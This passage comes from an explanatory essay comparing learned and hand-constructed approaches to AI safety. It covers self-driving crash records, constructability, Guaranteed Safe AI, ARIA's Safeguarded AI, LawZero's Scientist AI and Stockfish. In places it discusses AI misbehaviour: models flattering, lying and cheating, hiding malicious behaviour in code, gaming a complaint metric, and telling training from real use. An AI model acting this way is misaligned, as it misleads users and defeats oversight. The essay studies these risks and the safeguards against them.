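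The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has opened several inquiries into Tesla. In October 2025 it began investigating 2.88 million cars equipped with FSD after 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla had entered a junction on a red light (Xinhua report carried in Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车*, 2026). A year earlier, NHTSA had opened a similar investigation after four crashes in poor visibility.

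In September 2026, NHTSA began examining how Tesla had certified its Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, it opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes. In November, Hill and Parkinson found federal records of three more deadly crashes in which Tesla's software was reportedly active, though the public versions are heavily redacted (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

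These documents contain no finding that end-to-end learning caused a crash. NHTSA has investigated Waymo too, including over robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, so a validation layer doesn't guarantee that a car will follow traffic law.

### Why the records don't settle which design is safer

Waymo's record may not be due to structure and checks alone, because its cars also have lidar and radar, while Tesla's rely on cameras. In fog, a car with radar may avoid a crash that a camera-only car would have, even if both run the same kind of network. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, lists Waymo as lidar-centred, Tesla as camera-only and Mobileye as camera-centred, so the companies differ in sensors as well as AI design.

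The two systems also operate in different areas. Waymo's cars drive on urban roads that the company has already mapped, a limitation raised by analysts quoted in Quartz (2026). Customers use FSD across whole countries, including on motorways and unfamiliar back roads. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, but the crashes happen at higher speeds, so the difference could favour either company depending on what one counts.

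A clean test, like the ones Wan and colleagues ran on detectors, would need two fleets with the same sensors and maps, in the same cities, one with a validation layer and one without. A company could run part of this test privately by counting how often its validation layer blocks a path and simulating what would have happened if the car had taken it. Waymo's public crash data don't include such counts. They show that a mostly learned system with designed checks can be safer than human drivers, but not how much of the safety comes from the checks.

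### What safety has preserved

The need for safety did not reverse the shift from hand-engineered to learned recognition that had happened on ImageNet. Even the companies that argue most strongly for structure now use learned networks for most recognition. Mobileye's triangulation is a partial exception, but it measures where objects are, and Mobileye relies mainly on learning to identify them. Waymo describes the old arrangement, with separate specialised modules for pedestrians and traffic lights, as "modular spaghetti" that became impossible to maintain.

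The need for safety did give companies a reason to keep some structure around the networks. A safety checker has to know the distance to the car ahead to apply a rule about following distance, so it can check very little if the network outputs only steering and acceleration. Waymo names safety validation as one reason for making its networks output readable objects and road features. Tesla's readable outputs show that even a company committed to end-to-end learning needs some of this structure, if only to debug its cars.

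A checker also needs less recognition than a driver does. To brake for an obstacle, it has to detect something solid 40 metres ahead, which lidar can do without distinguishing a cow from a horse. Traffic law is harder to check this way. A programmer can write "do not exceed the limit in an active school zone" in one line, but the car still has to recognise the sign, read the limit and determine whether the zone is active.

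## What do proposals for constructed AI build by hand, and what do they leave to learning?

Like the self-driving companies, researchers who want to make more general AI safe by construction have to decide what to write by hand and what to leave to learning, and their proposals differ greatly. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon want nearly the whole system to be code that people can read. LawZero, a research organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded, wants to train a large network and make it safe by choosing what training rewards.

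Eric Drexler set out a forerunner of these plans, Comprehensive AI Services, in 2019. He argued that society could get the benefits of general AI without a single general agent, because many narrow services could together cover the same tasks. In a household robot, for example, one program might wash the dishes and another walk the dog. His proposal limits what each program does but leaves open how to build it, so the dishwashing program could still be a neural network that nobody can interpret.

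### Constructability

Segerie and Gédéon's 2024 proposal keeps the narrow services and adds a way to build them. Developers start with a simple program in plain code. When it fails at something, a language model drafts an edit (a pull request), which enters the program only after automatic tests and a review. If a dishwashing robot drops wet glasses, the edit might be one rule that slows the arm when a glass is wet. A reviewer can read that rule and confirm that nothing else has changed, whereas retraining a network on more wet glasses can alter all its weights.

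The main precedent for these proposals is Stockfish, a chess program that played better than any human while it was still entirely ordinary code. Its rating rose by more than 700 points while the code stayed about the same length. A player with a 700-point lead can expect to score about 98% against the weaker player. Chess suits this way of improving code unusually well, though, because developers can test an edit by having the program play thousands of games against the previous version. But in 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network.

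Segerie and Gédéon also point to systems in which language models already write code. In Eureka, a language model writes the formula that rewards a simulated robot during training, and its formulas have outperformed those of human experts. The formula is short and readable, but the robot's controller is still a trained network. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, comes closer to what they want. It writes a small function for each new skill, so anyone can read the functions to see what it can do. Under constructability, developers would check all the functions before release, remove dangerous ones such as those for fighting humans, and allow no learning afterwards.

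The language model that writes the code would be a powerful trained network, so Segerie and Gédéon would confine it to the laboratory and release only the code, after an audit. They think this would take an international agreement. They also make the large assumption, for now, that the model does not skilfully hide harmful behaviour. One reader of the proposal brought up the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent.

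Size could also make an audit difficult. By their estimate, someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, about as many as they give for Apple's macOS. A reviewer who read 200 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to read the program once. AI systems would have to do most of the reviewing, so the people in charge would again be relying on trained networks.

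### A flower recogniser made of named parts

Segerie and Gédéon tested the idea on ImageNet photographs, so their prototype is closely related to the hand-engineered systems that lost the 2012 ImageNet competition. They asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write an ontology, here a chart of how visible parts combine into objects. Claude worked through training photographs and extended the chart to fit each one. One entry links a construction company's details and safety warnings to a posted sign, and the sign to a temporary fence. The chart grew in proportion to the number of photographs, so it would become unmanageable at ImageNet's 1.2 million unless a language model could merge and simplify the entries along the way.

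For the recogniser, they chose one category of flower and a much simpler chart. They used Segment Anything, a large trained network from Meta, to divide photographs into regions. They then trained a tiny convolutional network to recognise petals and another to recognise the disk at the centre of a flower. They combined these into a network that recognised flower heads with 85% accuracy. People can therefore read the names of the parts and how they connect, but the petal network still had to learn what a petal looks like in pixels.

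The complete system classified 76% of photographs correctly in a test where half the photographs showed the flower, so guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network with three convolutional layers and 1,000 parameters, trained directly on the task, scored 92%, making a third as many errors.

It is unclear how the two systems compare in size. The current text gives both a limit of 1,000 parameters, but for the constructed system this limit applies to each small network, so the whole may have been larger than the network that beat it. In a comment, a reader quoted an earlier version of the result, with 79% instead of 76% and a limit of 1,000 neurons for each small network, and asked whether one of the units was a typing error. If a neuron means a filter, the difference is large, because a filter of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, so 1,000 of them would have at least 27,000.

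The history of object detectors suggests two possible causes of the gap, though the experiment does not isolate either. One is that parts chosen by people may be poor guides for a detector, as Felzenszwalb and colleagues had warned. The other is that the petal network is trained separately, so it learns to find petals in general rather than whatever best distinguishes this flower from everything else.

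The plan's central question is whether general ability requires densely connected networks. Segerie and Gédéon call this "non-connectionism scalability", and one small test can't settle it. They ask whether plain code or a hybrid could beat GPT-2, or AlphaZero, a network that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. They take some hope from researchers who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. This shows that people can learn some of the concepts a network uses, although nobody has yet turned them into a program that plays as well as AlphaZero.

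### Guaranteed Safe AI

Segerie and Gédéon prefer code review to mathematical proof because they think a proof about the real world needs an extremely detailed and accurate model of it. Dalrymple and colleagues nonetheless consider such guarantees necessary for powerful systems. Of their three components (world model, specification and verifier), the world model has the widest task because it must cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification. Where possible, it should cautiously allow for more outcomes than will occur.

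Suppose a small neural network controls the pump that fills a 100-litre water tank, and decides once a minute whether the pump should run. The three components could be:

- **World model:** in one minute, the pump adds at most 5 litres if it is on and nothing if it is off. People may take out any amount of water, including none.
- **Specification:** the tank never holds more than 100 litres.
- **Verifier:** a program that searches for a proof that the network's decisions always keep the tank within that limit.

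The proof has two steps. If the pump is off whenever the tank holds 95 litres or more, the tank can't overflow, because below 95 litres one minute adds at most 5, and from 95 upwards it adds nothing. It remains to show that the network really does switch the pump off at those levels. Suppose training has produced the rule

score = 4 − max(0, level − 90)

and the pump runs when the score is positive. At 95 litres the score is 4 − 5 = −1, and it can only fall as the level rises, so the pump is off at every level from 95 upwards. Testing could cover only a sample of levels, while this proof covers all of them. Nobody has to know why training settled on 4 and 90. (Real networks have far more weights, which makes the second step much harder.)

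As in this example, the system that makes the decisions can be a network that nobody understands. Learning can also enter the safety components themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of making each component by how much safety it would provide, and the rankings include these options:

| Component | Most readable | With more learning | Weak assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | equations that engineers write, as for aircraft controllers | a program that a language model writes and experts audit | a trained simulator that nobody can read |
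| Specification | hand-written rules for limited properties | logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some concepts | rules in plain language that an opaque AI interprets |
| Verifier | a proof short enough for people to follow | a long proof that AI finds and a simple program checks | tests and deliberate attempts to cause failures |

Proof search is the easiest place to use learning safely. A trained system can search for a proof by any method, because a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check the result. If the proof is invalid, the checker rejects it.

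World models and specifications have no such simple check. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the person and the situation, so the world model would have to be very detailed. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. Designers could use a measurable substitute, such as user complaints, but a capable system might then reduce complaints without reducing harm.

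Earlier vision researchers faced a similar problem when they tried to define a wheel in terms of pixels. A specification can leave the definition of a concept to a neural network, but the proof covers only what that network recognises. If the network fails to recognise some kinds of harm, the system can cause them without violating the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest starting with narrow properties, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

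### When the model of the world is wrong

The main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. If the model leaves out rain that can get into the water tank, the proof about the pump is still valid, but the tank may overflow.

One reply is that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a system that provably obeys the specification in the model will obey it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the tank, suppose the chance is one in a million per minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the guarantee for a full year is only about 59%. To reach 99.95%, the chance of error would have to be one in a billion per minute. The formula makes the assumption visible, but someone still has to justify the value of ε without help from the proof.

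Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably. Such planning requires good predictions, so if an AI can be that dangerous, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. The argument is persuasive, but the accurate model might exist only inside a trained network. They concede that a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both readable and highly accurate.

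They get around this by describing a range of possible behaviour without predicting what any person will do. In the tank example, people can take out any amount of water. RSS, the rule for following distances, similarly allows for a range of braking by the car in front. A wider range makes the assumption safer and the system more cautious.

Finally, they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model these are at least written down. This is an advantage over testing, because engineers can check a written model for omissions such as the missing rain. But people may wrongly take "guaranteed" to cover the assumptions as well.

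### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, turned these ideas into a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, with David Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim, which was to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA hoped for numerical guarantees of the kind people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The Next Web (2024) reported that the agency wanted to demonstrate a proof of concept in one such area by the end of the programme.

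The plan divided the work among three groups. The first would build the language and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second, a machine-learning group, would use leading AI models to help experts write the world models and to train the systems that do the job. The third would apply the results in industry. For example, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of the chain. People would set the rules and check the assumptions, while trained networks would do much of the modelling and all of the control.

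ARIA set aside £18 million for the machine-learning work and funded several teams to prepare full proposals, but cancelled this part of the programme in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable, because many of the abilities it was meant to develop would probably "come online soon by default". Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would reject all the applicants.

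This decision partly resembles the events of 2012. A programme devoted to safety by construction concluded that general-purpose models, which companies were training for other reasons, would soon do the specialised learning better than its own teams could. It did not conclude the same about the designed parts, and it moved the £18 million into the software for models, specifications and proofs.

Nora Ammann later took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives another reason for the change of course. The original plan was partly meant to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. She now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient to AI already in use. ARIA adds that progress had disproved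 the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to use AI to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties, and a separate team will attack what each one builds. Ammann cites a precedent from DARPA, the American defence research agency, whose verified software withstood sustained attacks in real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Software is also easier to model than a city or a patient, because people have defined exactly what each instruction does.

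Ammann's thesis divides the work between people and trained systems. AI agents would write most of the software and search for evidence that it is safe. This evidence can be a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. Suppose a heating controller halves the difference e between the actual and the desired temperature every minute. The function V = e² is a certificate that the temperature will settle, because each minute V falls to (0.5e)² = 0.25e², a quarter of its previous value. Nobody could write such a function by hand for a complicated controller, but a neural network can learn one, and a small trusted program can then check it.

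People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because the proofs depend on them. Ammann's plans include tools that look for hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and monitors that compare a running system with its world model. The plans also include help for people deciding together how much risk is acceptable. Ammann acknowledges that the help people can get from AI agents still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are.

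The change makes the programme more practical but narrower. A firewall with a proof can protect a power station from an attack by an AI system, but it does not make the attacking system safe, which was closer to the original goal.

### Scientist AI

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. It aims to keep the learning but remove the goals that training can produce by accident. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) had proposed the idea a few months earlier under the name Scientist AI.

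Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces these behaviours to the two stages of ordinary training. Language models first learn to imitate text written by people pursuing their own goals. Developers then reward the models for completing tasks and for giving answers that people approve of. If people give higher marks to answers that agree with them, for example, training favours flattery, even though nobody asked for it.

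The core of Scientist AI is a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Wiblin summarises the difference as a change in the question from "What would a human say next?" to "What is probably true?"

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the data as the first step in training the Predictor. Suppose a restaurant review contains the sentence "The soup is excellent". An ordinary language model learns to write such sentences. For the Predictor, a program would record that a certain reviewer wrote the sentence on a certain date. Only measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would go in as facts. Whether the soup is excellent would be an unknown that might help explain the review.

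The ideal answer follows from Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how well it fits the evidence. Suppose half of all soups are excellent. Reviewers praise 80% of the excellent ones and, because some reviewers are generous or paid, 40% of the others. Out of 100 soups, they praise 40 excellent ones and 20 others, so a praised soup has a 40 ÷ 60, or about 67%, chance of being excellent. The Predictor should learn to approximate such answers for any statement, given everything in its data.

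The other main feature of the plan is consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Suppose a system forecasts that a bank will fail, and the forecast makes depositors panic, which causes the bank to fail. If developers rewarded forecasts that came true, training would favour forecasts that cause their own success. Under LawZero's rule, the failure may enter a later dataset as an event to explain, but training does not reward the forecast for it. Developers also may not choose between versions of the Predictor based on what happened after release.

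The Predictor only answers questions, so ordinary code around it handles any actions. This code includes a guardrail, which queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the code releases an answer and if the code withholds it. Suppose the probabilities are 0.3% and 0.1%. Releasing the answer then roughly triples the odds of harm, which raises their natural logarithm by about 1.1. If the limit on that increase is 0.5, the code withholds the answer. People can read this rule and change the limit, but the two probabilities come from the network.

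LawZero wants to use the same guardrail on other companies' AI. The guardrail would estimate the risk of each action that an agent such as Claude or Gemini proposes, and block any whose risk is above the limit. LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that can be attached to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

### Safe by design without being hand-built

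Scientist AI doesn't fit the usual idea of constructed AI, because nobody would write the Predictor's weights by hand, and they would be as opaque as AlexNet's. People instead design the form of the data, the training objective and the code around the network. If the approach works, the system's safety will come from these choices, so it would count as safe by construction.

A second learned component, the Explainer, makes some of the reasoning readable so that people can inspect it. For a hard question, it proposes intermediate statements in plain language, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. Bengio and colleagues admit that the network might still hold information it can't express in words and that never appears in an explanation.

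Their argument for safety concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the odds of a specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place. They prove that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

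The proof takes a few lines if one assumes that C has a limit. The important question is whether C and R are both small, and the argument that they are is informal. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training gives no reward for harmful effects, so it would increase the share of dangerous Predictors only by accident. They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each misjudgement had a 1% probability and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

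Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The example may still understate the danger, because a network's errors usually have common causes. A Predictor that underestimated the harm of flattery could make the same mistake in all 10,000 turns without any hidden plan. Mobileye's calculation about two perception systems had the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues say nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large but not prove that it is small.

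The guardrail also checks one answer at a time. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1, each would pass a limit of 0.5. But if their effects added up, together they would raise the log-odds by 10, multiplying the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate check that the whole series of answers is safe, but leave the method for future work.

The theorem covers hidden goals in the Predictor, but not deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data, or agents built on top of the Predictor. It also measures danger by the ideal probabilities that follow from the training data, so even a perfect Predictor would miss a hazard if the data contained no sign of it.

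*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a more practical objection. If asked how to cure cancer, a Predictor without goals might describe a plan that starts with building an AI agent that has goals. The guardrail might block this answer, but only if the designers' definition of harm covers it and the Predictor detects the risk. If people followed the plan, the safety argument would not apply to the new agent.

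There is little experimental evidence about Scientist AI so far. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the program that separates claims from facts, but no finished method. LawZero's research page lists one experimental paper, which tests other developers' language models rather than Scientist AI. In its experiments, models with 8 to 32 billion weights could easily detect when researchers had disturbed their internal signals. This matters for safety because a model might use such cues to distinguish training from real use.

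LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) nevertheless argues that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the training that makes the Predictor accurate also penalises the errors it would need to deceive. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how accurate a Predictor can be for a given amount of computing power. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

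## Does the argument from computer vision carry over to constructed AI?

All the proposals for constructed AI would have to compete with systems that developers train in the ordinary way. Hand-engineered vision lost that kind of competition within about two years, and its defeat suggests a general argument:

1. Designed systems improve mainly through the work of experts, who are scarce.
2. Learned systems improve with data and computing power, which grow much faster than the supply of experts.
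3. Developers adopt whatever performs best.
4. Constructed AI is designed, so its progress depends on experts.
5. Therefore learned AI will displace constructed AI.

If the premises hold, a head start for constructed AI would only delay the outcome. But the premises are not equally secure, and they fit some proposals much better than others.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for the first two premises in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concludes that general methods which exploit computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". He argues that researchers tend to plan as if the available computing power were fixed, which would make adding their own knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so far more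 of it is available soon after a typical project ends. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years, while a team of ten experts would have to grow to 320 to match that increase.

Sutton describes how researchers repeatedly build what they know into their systems. This helps at first and is satisfying, but the systems later stop improving, and the breakthrough comes from people who took the opposite approach and scaled up search or learning. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. His example from vision is the replacement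 of SIFT and similar features.

He also makes the stronger claim that the contents of minds are too complicated for anyone to write down. He concludes that researchers should build only the methods for finding such knowledge, and aim for AI agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have ...".

The AlexNet team claimed only that learning beats programming for complicated tasks with many noisy cues. The claim doesn't cover tasks such as calculating depth from two cameras, for which people can write down the exact formula. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also reported that all the team's experiments suggested the results would improve if researchers simply waited for faster graphics cards and bigger datasets, and they did improve. Meta's Xray-Visual has about 33 times as many weights as AlexNet and learned from about 12,500 times as many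 examples. The number of vision engineers has certainly not grown as much as the number of examples.

The essay is less reliable as history. It is very short, and Sutton uses only examples that fit his argument and doesn't look for cases where built-in knowledge lasted. He writes that modern vision has discarded SIFT, which is true of recognition but not of 3D reconstruction.

### How much human design does learning still need?

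About a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson*, where he argued that learning still relies on human ingenuity, but in different places. People designed convolution, and they still choose each network's layout and supply knowledge by labelling its training data. Brooks would count the total cost of a solution, including that labour and the electricity. He estimates that a self-driving car's computers need about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

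Brooks also thinks networks make mistakes because of what their designers leave out. People see a red object as red in most kinds of light, an ability called colour constancy. The networks of the time had no stage for this, and he blames its absence for a well-known error in which a network classified a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

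Brooks is right that the argument draws too sharp a line between designed and learned systems. But his best example, the convolutional network, has become weaker since 2019, because the transformers that now do most image recognition build in fewer assumptions about images. Much of the labelling work is also no longer needed, because models can learn from billions of captions that people had already written for their own purposes. Brooks expected the slowdown in chip improvement to make ever-larger networks impractical, but developers kept building them.

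It also matters how widely the built-in knowledge applies. Convolution helps a network recognize every kind of object, whereas a hand-written rule for wheels helps only with wheels. One reader commented under Brooks's post that the trick is to encode knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Wavelet filters fit this description, since fixing them in advance reduced accuracy only slightly.

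Sutton's own position is more moderate than the slogan others have made of his essay. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that built-in knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, but that they have in practice because people fond of existing knowledge tended to neglect learning. He regards language models as both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they absorbed enormous amounts of computation but learn from a finite supply of text that people wrote. Javed, his former student, adds that artificial training data doesn't remove the limit, because experts have to decide what data to generate.

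If they are right, learned systems also depend on scarce human work, and the second premise is weaker for data than for computing power. But this would not help constructed AI much. The leading models have kept improving so quickly that ARIA dropped its plan for its own machine-learning team. And the successor Sutton has in mind would contain even less human knowledge. At MIT in May 2026, he described an agent that learns continually from its own experience and whose core might be about five pages of code, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Reading those five pages would reveal little about what the agent had learned.

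Sutton regards the lesson as an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70. He said this in *Richard Sutton*, when Patel asked whether the lesson would still apply once millions of AI researchers could work on hand-built solutions.

### What happened in chess

Chess is a good test of the pattern because one program, Stockfish, switched from a designed evaluation to a learned one while its developers kept measuring its strength. A chess program has two main parts. The search works out which positions could follow from each move, and the evaluation gives those positions scores, such as +1 for being roughly a pawn ahead.

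Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips moves that can't affect the decision. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it at +0.5 even after the opponent's best reply. If it then finds a reply to move B that leaves it at −1, it can drop B without checking the other replies, because the opponent could choose that one.

Until August 2020, the evaluation was a formula that experts had written in terms of chess concepts. The program's rating rose by more than 700 points while it was still ordinary code like this. Its developers had the ideas, but they tested and tuned the formula by having versions of the program play huge numbers of games, on computer time that volunteers donated. Its long rise therefore shows what experts can do with a lot of computation and an exact measure of success.

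Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the learned alternative, a neural network small enough to run on an ordinary processor. Its developers trained it on millions of positions, each scored by a search to moderate depth. A typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program needs to recalculate only part of the network.

In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. It scored 63% of the available points, which corresponds to a lead of about 93 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating. For comparison, Stockfish gained about 80 Elo points a year on average between 2016 and 2021. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the program with the network searched only half as many positions per second. Its better evaluation of each position more than made up for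 the slower search.

According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the developers soon found that the program played better if it used the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material. In lopsided positions the old formula was good enough, and it was faster. Combining the two gained another 20 points. Stockfish kept the formula in some form until version 16.1, released in 2024.

| Version | Evaluation | Gain over the version before |
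|---|---|---|
| 12 (September 2020) | network for balanced positions, written formula for the rest | about 130 points |
| 16.1 (2024) | network only | up to 27 points |
| 18 (January 2026) | network with added inputs that describe threats | up to 46 points |

The estimate for version 12 comes from *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The Stockfish project reports that version 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 more points.

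People still write Stockfish's search, which examines more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware, according to the project. This fits Sutton's account, since he names both search and learning as methods that improve with computing power. A neural network replaced the handwritten knowledge about what makes a position good. But human design returned to this part in a small way with version 18, whose threat inputs give the network a concept it would otherwise have had to learn.

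Stockfish also shows that a written framework can guarantee some of a program's behavior even when part of the program is learned. As long as the code for the rules is correct, Stockfish can't make an illegal move, however badly its network evaluates a position. Dalrymple and colleagues want something similar for AI in the physical world, but chess is an easier case because its rules are a complete and exact world model that fits on a few pages. The network also made Stockfish's evaluations harder to interpret. Before 2020, a user could find out which terms of the formula had lowered Stockfish's score for a position. The developers gave that up for playing strength, which was the only thing their tests measured.

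### Does constructed AI depend on experts?

Segerie and Gédéon deny that the argument from computer vision carries over to constructed AI. They read the Bitter Lesson as requiring computation and search, both of which their plan uses, but not deep learning. More computing power would allow more attempts to improve the code, much as it did in the testing of Stockfish.

This is a reasonable answer to Sutton's economic point, but a weaker one to his claim that the contents of minds are too complicated to write down. He does say that the search for such knowledge should be "by our methods, not by us", and a language model searching for code would qualify. But Segerie and Gédéon also want people to be able to read the result, which puts a limit on its complexity that trained networks don't have. So even if AI programmers ended the shortage of experts, the plan would work only if general ability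 can take a form short and orderly enough to review. The early evidence isn't encouraging, since the chart that Claude wrote for ImageNet grew in proportion to the number of photographs.

Guaranteed Safe AI needs experts to write or check its world models and specifications, but it doesn't always need more expert work as the AI improves. In the water tank example, the model and the safety limit would stay the same if a better network controlled the pump, and a program could search for the new proof. The amount of expert work is closer to fixed for each application, though it can still be large. ARIA's biopharmaceutical team interviewed more than 80 people to model a single supply chain.

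The displacement argument's premise is mostly false for Scientist AI, because the Predictor would improve with data and computing power like any other network. The cost of its unusual data and training could still make it uncompetitive. The argument is therefore most damaging to constructability, which would require people to be able to read nearly all of the system's knowledge.

### The alignment tax

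On ImageNet and in chess, people adopted the best performer because performance was all they measured. In other markets, a safer system can survive if the alignment tax, meaning what developers give up to make it safe, is low enough.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to use the unsafe version. If it is total, the safe version is useless, and people must choose between an unsafe system and none. The true figure presumably lies in between. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways to respond: companies and governments can become willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it. Researchers might reduce it by developing algorithms that are easier to make safe, as constructability attempts, or by making existing algorithms safer, as LawZero hopes to do by attaching its guardrail to other companies' AI.

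However, the talk in *AI alignment landscape* (paulfchristiano, 2019) is mostly about systems that learn, as Rohin Shah points out in a comment. Shah doubts whether its way of dividing up the problem suits systems based on deduction equally well.

The tax can fall on development or on the finished product. Hubinger calls a proposal training competitive if a leading team can build the system without losing its lead, and performance competitive if the resulting system does what people want. Hubinger's review covers only proposals based on machine learning, so for constructed AI "training" has to mean the whole development process.

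A proposal can pass one test and fail the other. HOG detectors took little compute to train but performed worse than their competitors. A network with a safety proof might perform as well as any other, yet take so long to model and verify that its developers fall behind. Checking can also cause delays. Hubinger notes that a plan could become too expensive if training seldom produces a network transparent enough to pass inspection. If one network in 20 passed, a team would need an average of 20 training runs to get one that did.

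Hubinger also discusses a plan in which people answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones. The plan would fall short on performance if some questions depend on flashes of insight that this process can't reproduce. Constructability has the same weakness, because it assumes that a task can be divided into parts that people understand.

### What a buyer might pay for

Whether the best performer wins also depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a recycling plant sorts a million items a year. A trained sorter puts 98% of them in the right place and a constructed one 95%, and each misplaced item costs $2. A battery that reaches the shredder can also start a fire, which costs $10 million. The chance of a fire is 1% a year with the trained sorter. It is 0.1% with the constructed one, because a written rule stops the belt whenever a metal detector's reading exceeds a set limit.

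| System | Misplaced items | Expected cost of fires | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | $40,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 |
| Constructed | $100,000 | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| Trained, with the written rule added | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |

The constructed sorter makes two and a half times as many mistakes as the trained one but costs $30,000 less in total. This advantage is easily lost. The extra mistakes cost $60,000 a year, so the constructed sorter is worth buying only if it reduces the chance of a fire by at least 0.6 percentage points. If the trained sorter's chance of a fire were 0.5%, its total cost would be $90,000, less than the constructed sorter's. If the sorters were only as accurate as the flower recognisers, 92% for the trained one and 76% for the constructed one, the extra mistakes would cost $320,000, and the constructed sorter would cost more in total even if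 it never caused a fire.

The buyer also has to believe the figures for fires. At 1% a year, a plant would have one fire per century on average, so its own records couldn't show which sorter is safer. The buyer would need records from many plants, or evidence from how the sorter works.

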